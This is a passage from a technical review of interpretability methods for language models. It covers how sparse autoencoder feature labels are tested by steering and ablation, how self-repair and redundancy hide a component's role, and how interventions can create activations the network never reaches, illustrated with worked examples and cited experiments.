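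Part of the gap may come from selection, since some of the experts' features were public presets for steering. But the agents' results show that a feature can respond to the right texts and still have little influence on what the model writes. Most of these features would have seemed about as good as the experts' to someone who checked only the activating texts.

### Steering at several strengths

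Checking a feature's label at only one steering strength can also mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers should steer with the feature at a range of positive and negative strengths, and compare the results with steering along random directions and with several features together. They call the full set of results a steering grid.

One example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, labeled "AI self-disclaimer". It is most active on replies such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...". Researchers asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 replies at each intervention strength.

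| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The label predicts the fall on the left, where steering subtracts the feature, but not the fall on the right, where steering adds it. At +500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation and introspection instead of disclaiming more.

Only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were free of repetition and had a normally varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A standard check for broken text, which looks for very short replies and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, flagged none of the replies at +500. So on this model the second style is fully coherent in only a minority of replies, and the feature failed the rule that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had set in advance for counting a change of style as genuine.

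The better example comes from Gemma-2-2B, where a feature's label combines AI disclaimers with comparisons to humans. Intervening on the feature at a strength of −200 reduced the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective voice ("We could say we'd go with...") from 5.6% to 100%. These replies were almost as varied as ordinary ones, and 88.9% of them passed the stricter check for repetition. The label accounts for the drop in disclaimers, but it doesn't suggest that the model would start saying "we".

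Other features show why the whole range of steering strengths matters. For a Qwen feature labelled "metaphysical questions", philosophical vocabulary became rare at the highest strength, but 88.9% of those replies were word loops or nonsense, so the drop isn't good evidence of another change of style. For one labelled "humans creating art", the share of replies with philosophical vocabulary rose steadily, from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500, even though the label is about art.

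It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 Qwen features most closely tied to the model's philosophical style and found no other coherent case. But most of the text had broken down at the strengths that changed the style, so the screen had little chance of finding one. Those strengths are also large compared with the activations in Qwen's replies, which have an average length of about 840. Adding a vector of length 500 may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. The unexpected styles are therefore evidence against using the label to predict what steering will do, but weaker evidence about the feature's role in unsteered replies.

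### Random directions as controls

Any large enough change to a model's activations alters what the model writes, so researchers compare the effect of changing a feature with the effects of equally large changes in random directions. If the random changes have the same effect, the feature's label doesn't explain that effect.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this control to study three Qwen features labeled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when they subtracted any one of the features at a strength of 500. When they subtracted all three together, it produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of some of the content, even though none of the labels is related to recipes.

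The three directions overlap slightly, so subtracting each at strength 500 gives a combined push of length 955. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared this with 50 random directions at strength 1,000. Both kinds of push made the activations about one and a half times as long and turned them through about the same angle. Subtracting the three features produced the meaningless codes in 7 of 72 replies, while the random directions produced them in 6 of 2,400. On the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400. The size of the push therefore does not explain the codes.

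Steering in a random direction also affects the text. The randomly steered replies lost about a third of their variety, so the comparison has to look at a specific kind of change, such as the codes, rather than whether the text got worse. In the Gemma experiment, the difference was large even on a crude measure. Adding three features together broke 58.3% of replies to unrelated prompts, while random pushes of the same size broke 1.7%.

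Tests with random directions also leave open the possibility that subtracting any three meaningful features would ruin a recipe. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every feature, so it may do little damage because it misses everything the model uses. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose five other sets of three features, all active on ordinary text, and matched them for overlap and total size. The codes appeared in none of 360 replies. The original set therefore caused a distinctive kind of failure, even though the standard check flagged more replies as broken for each of the other sets.

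The counts are small, and the interventions are about as large as the activations themselves. Even so, comparison with other features tests a label better than comparison with random directions, which shows that the effect requires some meaningful direction but not whether it requires this one.

### Directions that match a feature and never activate

Researchers sometimes identify a feature by its direction instead of by the texts that activate it. They take a direction for a concept, for example from a probe, and look for the autoencoder direction closest to it. They usually measure closeness by the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions, and a value of 0.90 or more counts as a match.

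Bal tested this practice on the small network, whose 22 known features let a researcher check the answer. For each match, Bal presented inputs that contained only the known feature, removed the matching autoencoder feature and measured the change in the network's output. The effect was usually very specific to the target feature. In a well-trained autoencoder, the output for that feature typically changed 134 times as much as the average output for the others.

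Removing two of the 22 matching features in that autoencoder had no effect, although their cosines were above 0.999, because each was inactive on all 500 inputs that contained the known feature it matched. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 3 of 18 matches failed in the same way. Bal's abstract puts the figure at up to 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar, but that figure comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 best matches, including poor ones. Only one of the 17 inactive matches in that run passed the bar.

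The perfect but inactive matches came from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. The network had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions along one line, and the autoencoder learned only one direction for that line. Because the autoencoder's activations can't be negative, the learned feature activated for feature 1 and stayed at zero for feature 8. If the sign of the cosine is ignored, the learned feature looks like a perfect match for both.

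Steering with the same direction worked very well. When Bal subtracted it on inputs without feature 8, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the average output for the others. The later layers can respond to the direction even though the autoencoder never reports it as active for feature 8. The ablation failed because it had nothing to remove, so its failure doesn't show that the network ignores feature 8. The strong steering effect also doesn't show that the autoencoder feature is a good detector of feature 8. A researcher who wants to monitor a model needs evidence that the learned feature detects what its name says, and one who wants to steer the model needs evidence that changing the direction changes the output.

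These rates come from a very small network and one training run for each autoencoder. Bal also ran a limited test on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts and a lower matching threshold of 0.50. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching features never activated. A single autoencoder feature was the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Either that feature has several meanings or the concept directions were inaccurate, and the test doesn't show which. Checking whether a matched feature ever activates takes one pass of the texts through the encoder, so there is little reason to skip this check.

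### Effects that vary with the text

A feature may pass a test on one set of prompts and behave differently on others. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. The changes would all point in the same direction if a feature had one fixed effect, but they seldom did for any of the three types of sparse autoencoder tested.

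Hoang and colleagues explain some of this variation by separating features tied to a piece of information from features tied to an operation. A feature for Paris carries much the same information wherever it appears, unlike a feature that helps the model copy. One of their prompts gives a string of unrelated words, then "enlarged", then the same string again, and the model should answer "enlarged". Removing a copying feature should lower the logit for "enlarged" here and for some other word in another prompt. Features of this kind had widely scattered effects. The effects of features for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often followed a pattern, though usually one with several directions.

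Scattered effects don't refute a label that names an operation, such as copying a word. To test the copying label, the researcher has to measure the logit of whichever word the model should copy, rather than look for one word that always becomes less likely. Scattered effects are a more serious problem for a label that names a topic.

Some of this is predictable before any intervention. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered with 300 features in each of four language models. For each feature, Duan measured how consistent the change in the logits was across texts and how many later features the steering disturbed. The reasoning behind the predictions is that adding αd to the activations changes a later feature's activation φ by about

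α∇φ · d,

so a direction that overlaps with what many later features respond to should disturb many of them. Properties such as how crowded the directions around d are, and which features tend to be active together, did predict the side effects better than how often or how strongly the feature was active.

Duan then used the predictions to choose features and tested them on new texts. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. Only consistency clearly improved in Pythia-70M, while Llama-3.1-8B clearly showed only the reduction in disturbance, and the benefit in Gemma-2-2B was partial. The best predictors also differed between models, so a screening rule from one model may not work for another.

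### Whether these features steer better than simple methods

If labels were accurate and features were clean, sparse autoencoders should give researchers good control over a model. Wu and colleagues tested this with 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. They gave the model ordinary instructions, steered it towards a concept, and had a language model score the reply from 0 to 2 for mentioning the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

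3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. They also measured how well each method detected the concept in text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
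| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept as its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. This direction beat the autoencoder features at both detection and steering. The last two rows, which bear most directly on labels, show that choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the automatic labels.

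Bhalla and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in tests on ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and snow. Methods that treat each word in the model's vocabulary as a feature steered the model better than sparse autoencoders did. These features need no labels because each already stands for a word, and Bhalla and colleagues think labelling errors are a likely reason for the autoencoders' lower scores. Here too, prompting did better than the interventions, which often made the text less coherent.

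Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that better labels give much better steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each autoencoder feature, they looked for the tag whose posts it picked out most reliably. They dropped rare tags and features with little direct effect on the output, then steered with the 50 best feature-tag pairs. On several of the websites' topics, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still scored higher.

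The reply shows that some autoencoder features steer well, but its comparison with LoRA is uneven. The LoRA score comes from Wu and colleagues' 500 concepts, while the features were tested on 50 selected concepts with short, common labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the features' gain probably comes from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that the features nearly caught up with prompting in how well they made the model mention the concept, which easier concepts alone would not explain. They also say that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but *AxBench* describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, so a difference in how the two teams set it is unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

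They found that leaving out the step that screened features for their effect on the output lowered the steering scores only modestly, contrary to the pattern in AxBench and in Tan and colleagues' benchmark. So for these common topics, features chosen mainly by the texts they respond to tended to have the effects their labels predicted.

Prompting's lead over feature steering matters to anyone who wants to control a model, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering a form of controlled damage. It matters less for testing a label, because a prompt doesn't act on a chosen feature. The dispute is still useful for that test because it showed that features from one public collection of autoencoders steered poorly under automatic labels and fairly well under labels taken from people's own tags. A weak steering result may therefore reflect a bad label, and the feature may still do something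 specific that nobody has yet described correctly.

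## When a feature is used but its removal changes little

A network can use a feature and still give the same output after someone ablates it, because another part of the network supports that output as well. The simplest case is redundancy. Suppose two hidden units determine an output

y = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

and both units are at 1 on the current input. Setting h₁ to 0 leaves y at 1, and so does setting h₂ to 0, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0. Someone who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

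Integrated gradients does better here when applied to the two units with a baseline of zero. It raises both from 0 to 1 together. The slope with respect to each unit is 1 until their sum reaches 1, halfway through, and 0 after that, so each unit gets a score of 0.5. The method succeeds because it varies the two units together. The plain gradient is 0 for both and fails just as the single ablations do.

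As with the earlier two-input networks, though, a score of 0.5 doesn't show whether the output needs both units or only one.

### What a null result shows

If ablating a component changes nothing, the output did not need that component on the inputs tested, given the replacement value used. Several different arrangements inside the network produce this result:

- The output never depended on the component.
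- Another component was already supplying the same thing, as h₂ was.
- A backup that was inactive on the ordinary run became active after the ablation.
- A later component had been cancelling the first one's contribution, and stopped when there was nothing left to cancel.

If removing a component changes little, that is good evidence that the component is not necessary but much weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for copying that name to the output. In the intact model, the logit for the right name exceeds the logit for the wrong one by 2.57. Ablating all three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, because other heads compensate for most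 of the loss.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single units in the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant unit. They construct two units with identical activations, gradients and ablation effects. Removing a third component makes only one of them important, so no score computed from those measurements could have ranked the backup above the irrelevant unit.

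### Layers that make up for a missing layer

McGrath and colleagues measured two effects for every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer when nothing else changes. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

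Later layers partly compensated for an ablated layer by changing what they contributed. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 add much more to the correct answer. Late MLP layers, which process each word's vector separately, normally push down the logit of the leading answer, and they pushed it down less after the ablation. These two responses were strongest for ablations in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers.

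Researchers had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so they must have some other cause there.

### How partial and noisy self-repair is

Ablating a whole layer is a large change, and one might hope for tidier results from a smaller one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. They measured self-repair as

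(change in the logit of the correct next word) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was rarely complete, and its size varied greatly from one word to the next, even for a single head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation effect by a fixed factor.

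Part of the effect does not come from any later head or neuron. Just before computing the logits, these models divide the running sum of all the layers' outputs by a number S, which is proportional to the length of that sum. Removing a head usually makes the sum shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number S′, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If L is the original logit and ΔD the change in the head's direct effect, and nothing else changes, then

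change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · L + (S/S′) · ΔD.

Suppose L is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider this a rough guide. In one small model, setting a last-layer head to zero sometimes raised the logit that the head had been supporting, and only the normalisation came after that head.

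Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that oppose earlier components. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3x. By the definition above, the self-repair is 0.7x. But the head's total effect on the logit was only 0.3x, because its output also caused the subtraction. The ablation measured that effect correctly, and "repair" is a misleading word for the difference. When a backup becomes active only after the ablation, however, the small change does understate what the head was doing on the ordinary run.

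Self-repair may do only limited harm in practice. Rushing and Nanda point out that someone mapping the components behind a behaviour only needs to separate important components from unimportant ones. Components differ so much in importance that this is often still possible when self-repair hides a large fraction of each one's effect. Mistakes are most likely for borderline components, and on narrow sets of prompts where the repair is complete.

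### Whether the opposition was there before the ablation

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the ablated component when the model ran normally, and that the ablation releases this opposition.

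A single ablation cannot test this, because it compares only two states, component present and component absent. A backup that switches on and an opponent that gradually relaxes could look the same at both. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the component's activation in steps. They used pairs of prompts, x and x′, that differ only in whether the statement in them is true. If a unit has activation a(x) on one and a(x′) on the other, let

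m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

Writing the value v into the unit while the model reads x then amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose the unit is at 4 on one prompt and 2 on its partner. For the first prompt, m = 3 and Δ = −2, so setting the unit to 0 is a dose of 2(3 − 0)/(−2) = −3.

| Value written in | Dose on the prompt where the unit is normally 4 | Dose on the prompt where it is normally 2 |
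|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −3 | +3 |

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the unit its partner's value. Zero ablation instead sets the unit's activation to 0, which goes well past the partner's value on the first prompt and triples the unit's normal signal on the second. Someone who assumes that zero ablation removes the feature would therefore misread both results.

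Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the unit's average over the dataset is 3, mean ablation gives a neutral dose for this pair. But for a pair with activations of 3.6 and 3.4, replacing the first prompt's activation with 3 gives a dose of −5, because the two activations are so close. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction under mean ablation. Resample ablation from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on whether the sampled statement is true or false.

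The formula itself is only a change of units. The empirical claim concerns what later parts of the model do as the dose changes.

### Testing for a straight line

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, the average logit for words expressing the right verdict minus the average for words expressing the wrong one. In each model they identified a core of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's value with its value on the other statement in the pair removed 53% to 57% of the margin.

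They then used the models' weights to list other neurons and directions that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. For each of these, they measured its contribution E at several doses of the core. With the core held at a given dose, they replaced the direction's activation with the one it takes on the partner prompt, where they had dosed the core by the same amount in the opposite sense. E is the amount by which this lowers the margin, so a negative E means that the direction works against the correct verdict. They propose that

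E(λ) = c + γλ,

where c is the contribution at the neutral dose and γ is a fixed slope. A negative slope means that the direction opposes the core's signal, and a positive slope means that it reinforces it.

One neuron in the Mistral model had an effect on the margin of roughly E = −0.39 − 0.40λ. It lowered the margin by 0.79 on the ordinary run (λ = 1) and by 0.39 at the neutral dose, and it had almost no effect at the partner's value. This steady change doesn't fit a real backup, which should stay flat until the core's signal falls far enough and then rise. Someone who compared only the ordinary run with the partner's value might report that the neuron had compensated for the core by 0.79.

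The core could affect 81 of the listed directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 opposing the core and 16 reinforcing it. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where they accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

They also tested ten heads in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. Seven followed the law, and all seven opposed the core. Wang and colleagues had labelled seven of the ten heads backups when they first described the circuit, and five of those backups followed the law. Those five were therefore at least slightly active before the ablation, but their slopes were small, between −0.02 and −0.13, compared with −0.89 for a head already known to suppress whatever name the model is about to give.

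### What the dose account leaves open

A direction counted as following the law if it had a reliable slope, even if its response was not straight. A slightly curved line predicted responses at the new doses considerably better than a straight one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these directions respond gradually, but not that the response is exactly linear. Past a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer predicts them. Zero ablation in the example above falls in that range, so the law would not reliably predict its effect.

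The main experiment also covers only one task and one word of output. The ratio of 52 to 16 applies to directions chosen for their vocabulary and could be quite different elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, suggest that much of the repair may come from components other than the known suppressing heads. They ablated heads that retrieve a name from the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten such heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Known suppressing heads contributed 0.32 of this by subtracting less than usual, all the other heads and MLP layers together contributed 0.51, and normalisation supplied the rest. When they ablated twenty heads or more, the other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much as the suppressing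 heads.

Ahmad and colleagues could still be right, because some of those other components may also have been opposing the retrieval heads. Gupta and colleagues measured only the net change in those components between two states, so settling the question would require a graded experiment on each component.

They also found that repair depends on model size. They compared six models from one family, using ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the margin ended slightly above where it began. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the loss remained. On this task at least, a null result from an ablation is most misleading in small models, which researchers often use because they take less compute to run.

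### One property in several places

Redundancy can also come from how a researcher divides up the activations. A sparse autoencoder may split one property across several features, each active on some of the relevant texts or carrying part of the signal. Ablating one feature then leaves the others in place.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents the difference between its ordinary assistant voice and a character it is playing. In a preliminary check, for which they report no figures, ablating one autoencoder feature rarely changed the behaviour they had tied to it. They attribute this partly to splitting, in which several features represent the same property, and partly to repetition. The model can read the same information at several words, so removing it at one word leaves it available at the others. Splitting is a plausible explanation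 because measurements on other autoencoders found an average of between 1.5 and 3 features for each property.

In one example, two features in an early layer are active in most role-play and rarely active when the model answers as an assistant. When Danilov and colleagues subtracted either feature's direction, the model sounded more like an assistant trying to play a character than like the character itself. Subtracting both had the strongest effect.

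### Removing several components together

The most direct way to handle redundancy is to ablate components together. In the network that computes min(1, h₁ + h₂), ablating either h₁ or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both lowers it by 1. A joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects indicates that the components can substitute for each other. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues ablated the three name-copying heads and eight known backups together, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone.

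Testing every combination is impossible in a large network, so Gong and colleagues start from a set of components already known to matter. They ablate every other component twice, once with the known set intact and once with it removed, and rank the components by how much the effect grows. If h₁ is the known set, ablating h₂ has an effect of 0 with h₁ intact and 1 with h₁ removed, so h₂ scores 1. An irrelevant unit has no effect either time and scores 0. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

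On the GPT-2 circuit, this ranking separated the eight backups from other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score computed on the intact model alone. To test whether any severe damage would expose the same heads, Gong and colleagues also removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the original three for depth and for their effect on the output. The area fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. They then ablated the name-copying heads while holding the heads their method had selected at their ordinary activations, which stopped them from responding. This time the margin fell sharply, so the selected heads had been sustaining the answer.

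Joint ablation needs a starting set of components to remove together. Single ablations may not identify them, because removing one component can change little even when the network uses it. Direct effects or attribution scores on internal features can suggest where to start. Another option is to use the weights to find a group of connected heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) does this for heads that continue repeated sequences, then compares the damage from ablating five known heads, the rest of their group, and the whole group.

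Joint ablations can also give null results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the components that seemed to carry the distinction between living and non-living things, then searched the rest of the network for a backup. It found no small set of components that had taken over the task, but notes that the search would have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

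### Inserting a feature and changing it by degrees

Inserting a feature can reveal an effect that removing it misses, since either h₁ or h₂ alone is enough to raise y to 1. Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation because adding a direction can have an effect even when other features carry the same property. They steered each feature in both directions, over 12 prompts and several samples. Steering doesn't show that the model used the feature on the ordinary run. They also used one fixed strength, large enough to make the effects easy to read, so they did not measure how the effect grows with strength.

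Setting a component's activation to three or more levels between its values on two matched prompts can distinguish two reasons why removing it changes little. An opposing component may weaken steadily as the activation changes, or a backup component may switch on. Using levels in this range also keeps the activation closer to values the network produces itself than setting it to zero may.

Gradually reducing a single component is not enough when another can replace it. If h₂ is 1, y stays at 1 for any value of h₁ between 0 and 1. The dependence appears only when both units fall together. If both are set to α, the output is min(1, 2α), which stays at 1 until α drops below one half and then declines to 0. Integrated gradients uses these same runs to give each unit a score of 0.5, but the full curve also shows how far both units can fall before the output changes.

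## When an intervention produces an effect the network does not

An ablation can miss a feature that the network uses. An intervention can also cause the opposite error by changing the output through a computation that the network does not perform on ordinary inputs. A researcher who sees the expected change may then conclude that the network uses a feature when it does not, or overestimate how much the output depends on that feature.

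### States the network never reaches

An off-distribution activation is an internal state that the network does not reach on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that patching can produce such states even when every number it writes in comes from a real run. Suppose a layer has two units, and its activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Two of these activations lie on the edge, at c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r). Patching the first unit's value from the first activation into the second gives c + (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

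√(r² + r²) = r√2.

The patched activation is about 41% farther out than any natural activation for the class. Grant and colleagues prove that patching enough pairs produces activations outside the natural set for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. Such a box is the only shape in which each unit can take any of its values regardless of the other unit's value.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far activations move from their natural values under three methods that researchers use on language models: adding the difference between the means of two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one set must move, on average, to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from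 the natural ones than sets of natural activations were from each other. Some experiments probably cause much larger departures. For example, Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15.

A departure from the network's usual activations does not by itself make a conclusion wrong. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the intervention adds a stray vector v from the null space of W, meaning that Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, and nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless to claims about the output if the rest of the network gives the same output with or without it. Such a departure may still matter to someone who studies the steps in between.

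A pernicious departure activates a pathway that is silent on ordinary inputs. Their example is a network with three ReLU units that read four numbers, a, b, c and d:

- Unit 1 outputs 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5, or zero if that is negative.
- Unit 2 outputs b − 0.5, or zero if that is negative.
- Unit 3 outputs a + b − c − d, or zero if that is negative.

The network answers "class A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Each class has two ordinary states. A researcher subtracts the class-B mean from the class-A mean and adds the resulting vector, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class-B states.

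| State (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class-B state after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class-B state after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In both cases, the intervention changes the answer to "class A", as the researcher hoped. But in the first case, it does so only through unit 3, which is never active on an ordinary input. The experiment shows that the vector can change the answer, but not that the network normally distinguishes the classes this way.

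Grant and colleagues then move the altered state to the nearest blend of class-A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Unit 3 becomes inactive and the sum drops to zero, which they take as confirmation that the departure caused the effect. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because a blend of natural states can itself be unnatural. This blend is the midpoint of the two class-A states, but the network never reaches it, and it scores zero although both of those states count as class A.

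A departure can also have effects that the researcher's test inputs don't reveal. In an extended version of the network, a later layer receives a signal from the context and can also output "class C". No ordinary state produces that output while the signal is below 1, but the first altered state produces it once the signal exceeds 0.75. Someone who tested the intervention only with signals of 0.75 or less would think it affected only the choice between A and B.

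### Learning which direction to patch

These risks grow when a training procedure chooses the intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the standard procedure of this kind. The patching tests of Geiger and colleagues compare a network with a hypothesis about its intermediate steps, and DAS extends these tests to features that no single unit represents.

The researcher chooses a layer and a variable in the hypothesis, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. DAS then looks for a direction v, of length 1, that represents the variable. To test a candidate, it runs the network on a source input and a base input and sets the base activation to

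h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v.

The component along v now comes from the source, and everything else comes from the base. If v represents the order of the names, the network should answer as though only their order had changed. Training adjusts v to make that answer more likely, while the network's weights stay fixed. DAS can also learn several directions at once.

Training a direction v so that patching it changes the output finds features spread over many units, without a dictionary or labels for individual features. But because v was selected for this effect, the effect is not an independent test of v. The network may not normally use v, even though patching it changes the output.

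### A dormant pathway

In a network with three hidden units, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a direction can work without being used. The network receives a number x and returns it unchanged. Its hidden units and output are

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃.

Unit h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. Unit h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero for every input, so it is dormant. The input affects the output through unit h₃.

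Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. Patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Now patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead, which combines the disconnected and the dormant unit. The source and base activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),

and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5. The patch gives exactly the same result as patching h₃, without touching h₃. Unit h₁ supplies the difference between the inputs, and h₂ supplies the connection to the output. Patching either of them alone has no effect, because the output ignores h₁ and because h₂ is zero in both runs.

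Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. The name-copying heads rely on a signal from heads in layers 7 and 8 about whether the repeated name, John, came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the 3,072 hidden units of this MLP to make the model respond as though the names had swapped places. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A reduction above 100% means the model favours the repeated name on average.

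| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Share of answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| The whole running sum after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |

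Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, while patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. To find out why, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into two parts. The MLP turns its 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space don't affect its output. The disconnected part of the direction lies in those dimensions. Patching that part alone had no effect, but patching the direction without it removed only 13.5% of the logit difference, down from 46.7%. Most of the effect therefore needed both parts, as in the three-unit network.

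They also consider whether the layer might contain two representations of name order whose effects normally cancel, so that patching the whole layer changes both and has little net effect. They think this is unlikely because their analysis predicts such a direction in almost every MLP that lies between two components exchanging a signal, and it would be strange if all those layers contained cancelling copies.

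They conclude that DAS sometimes works. They regard the direction it learned in the running sum as faithful to the model's computation, and other experiments on the circuit support this. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the reduction was still 127.5%.

### Whether this is an illusion

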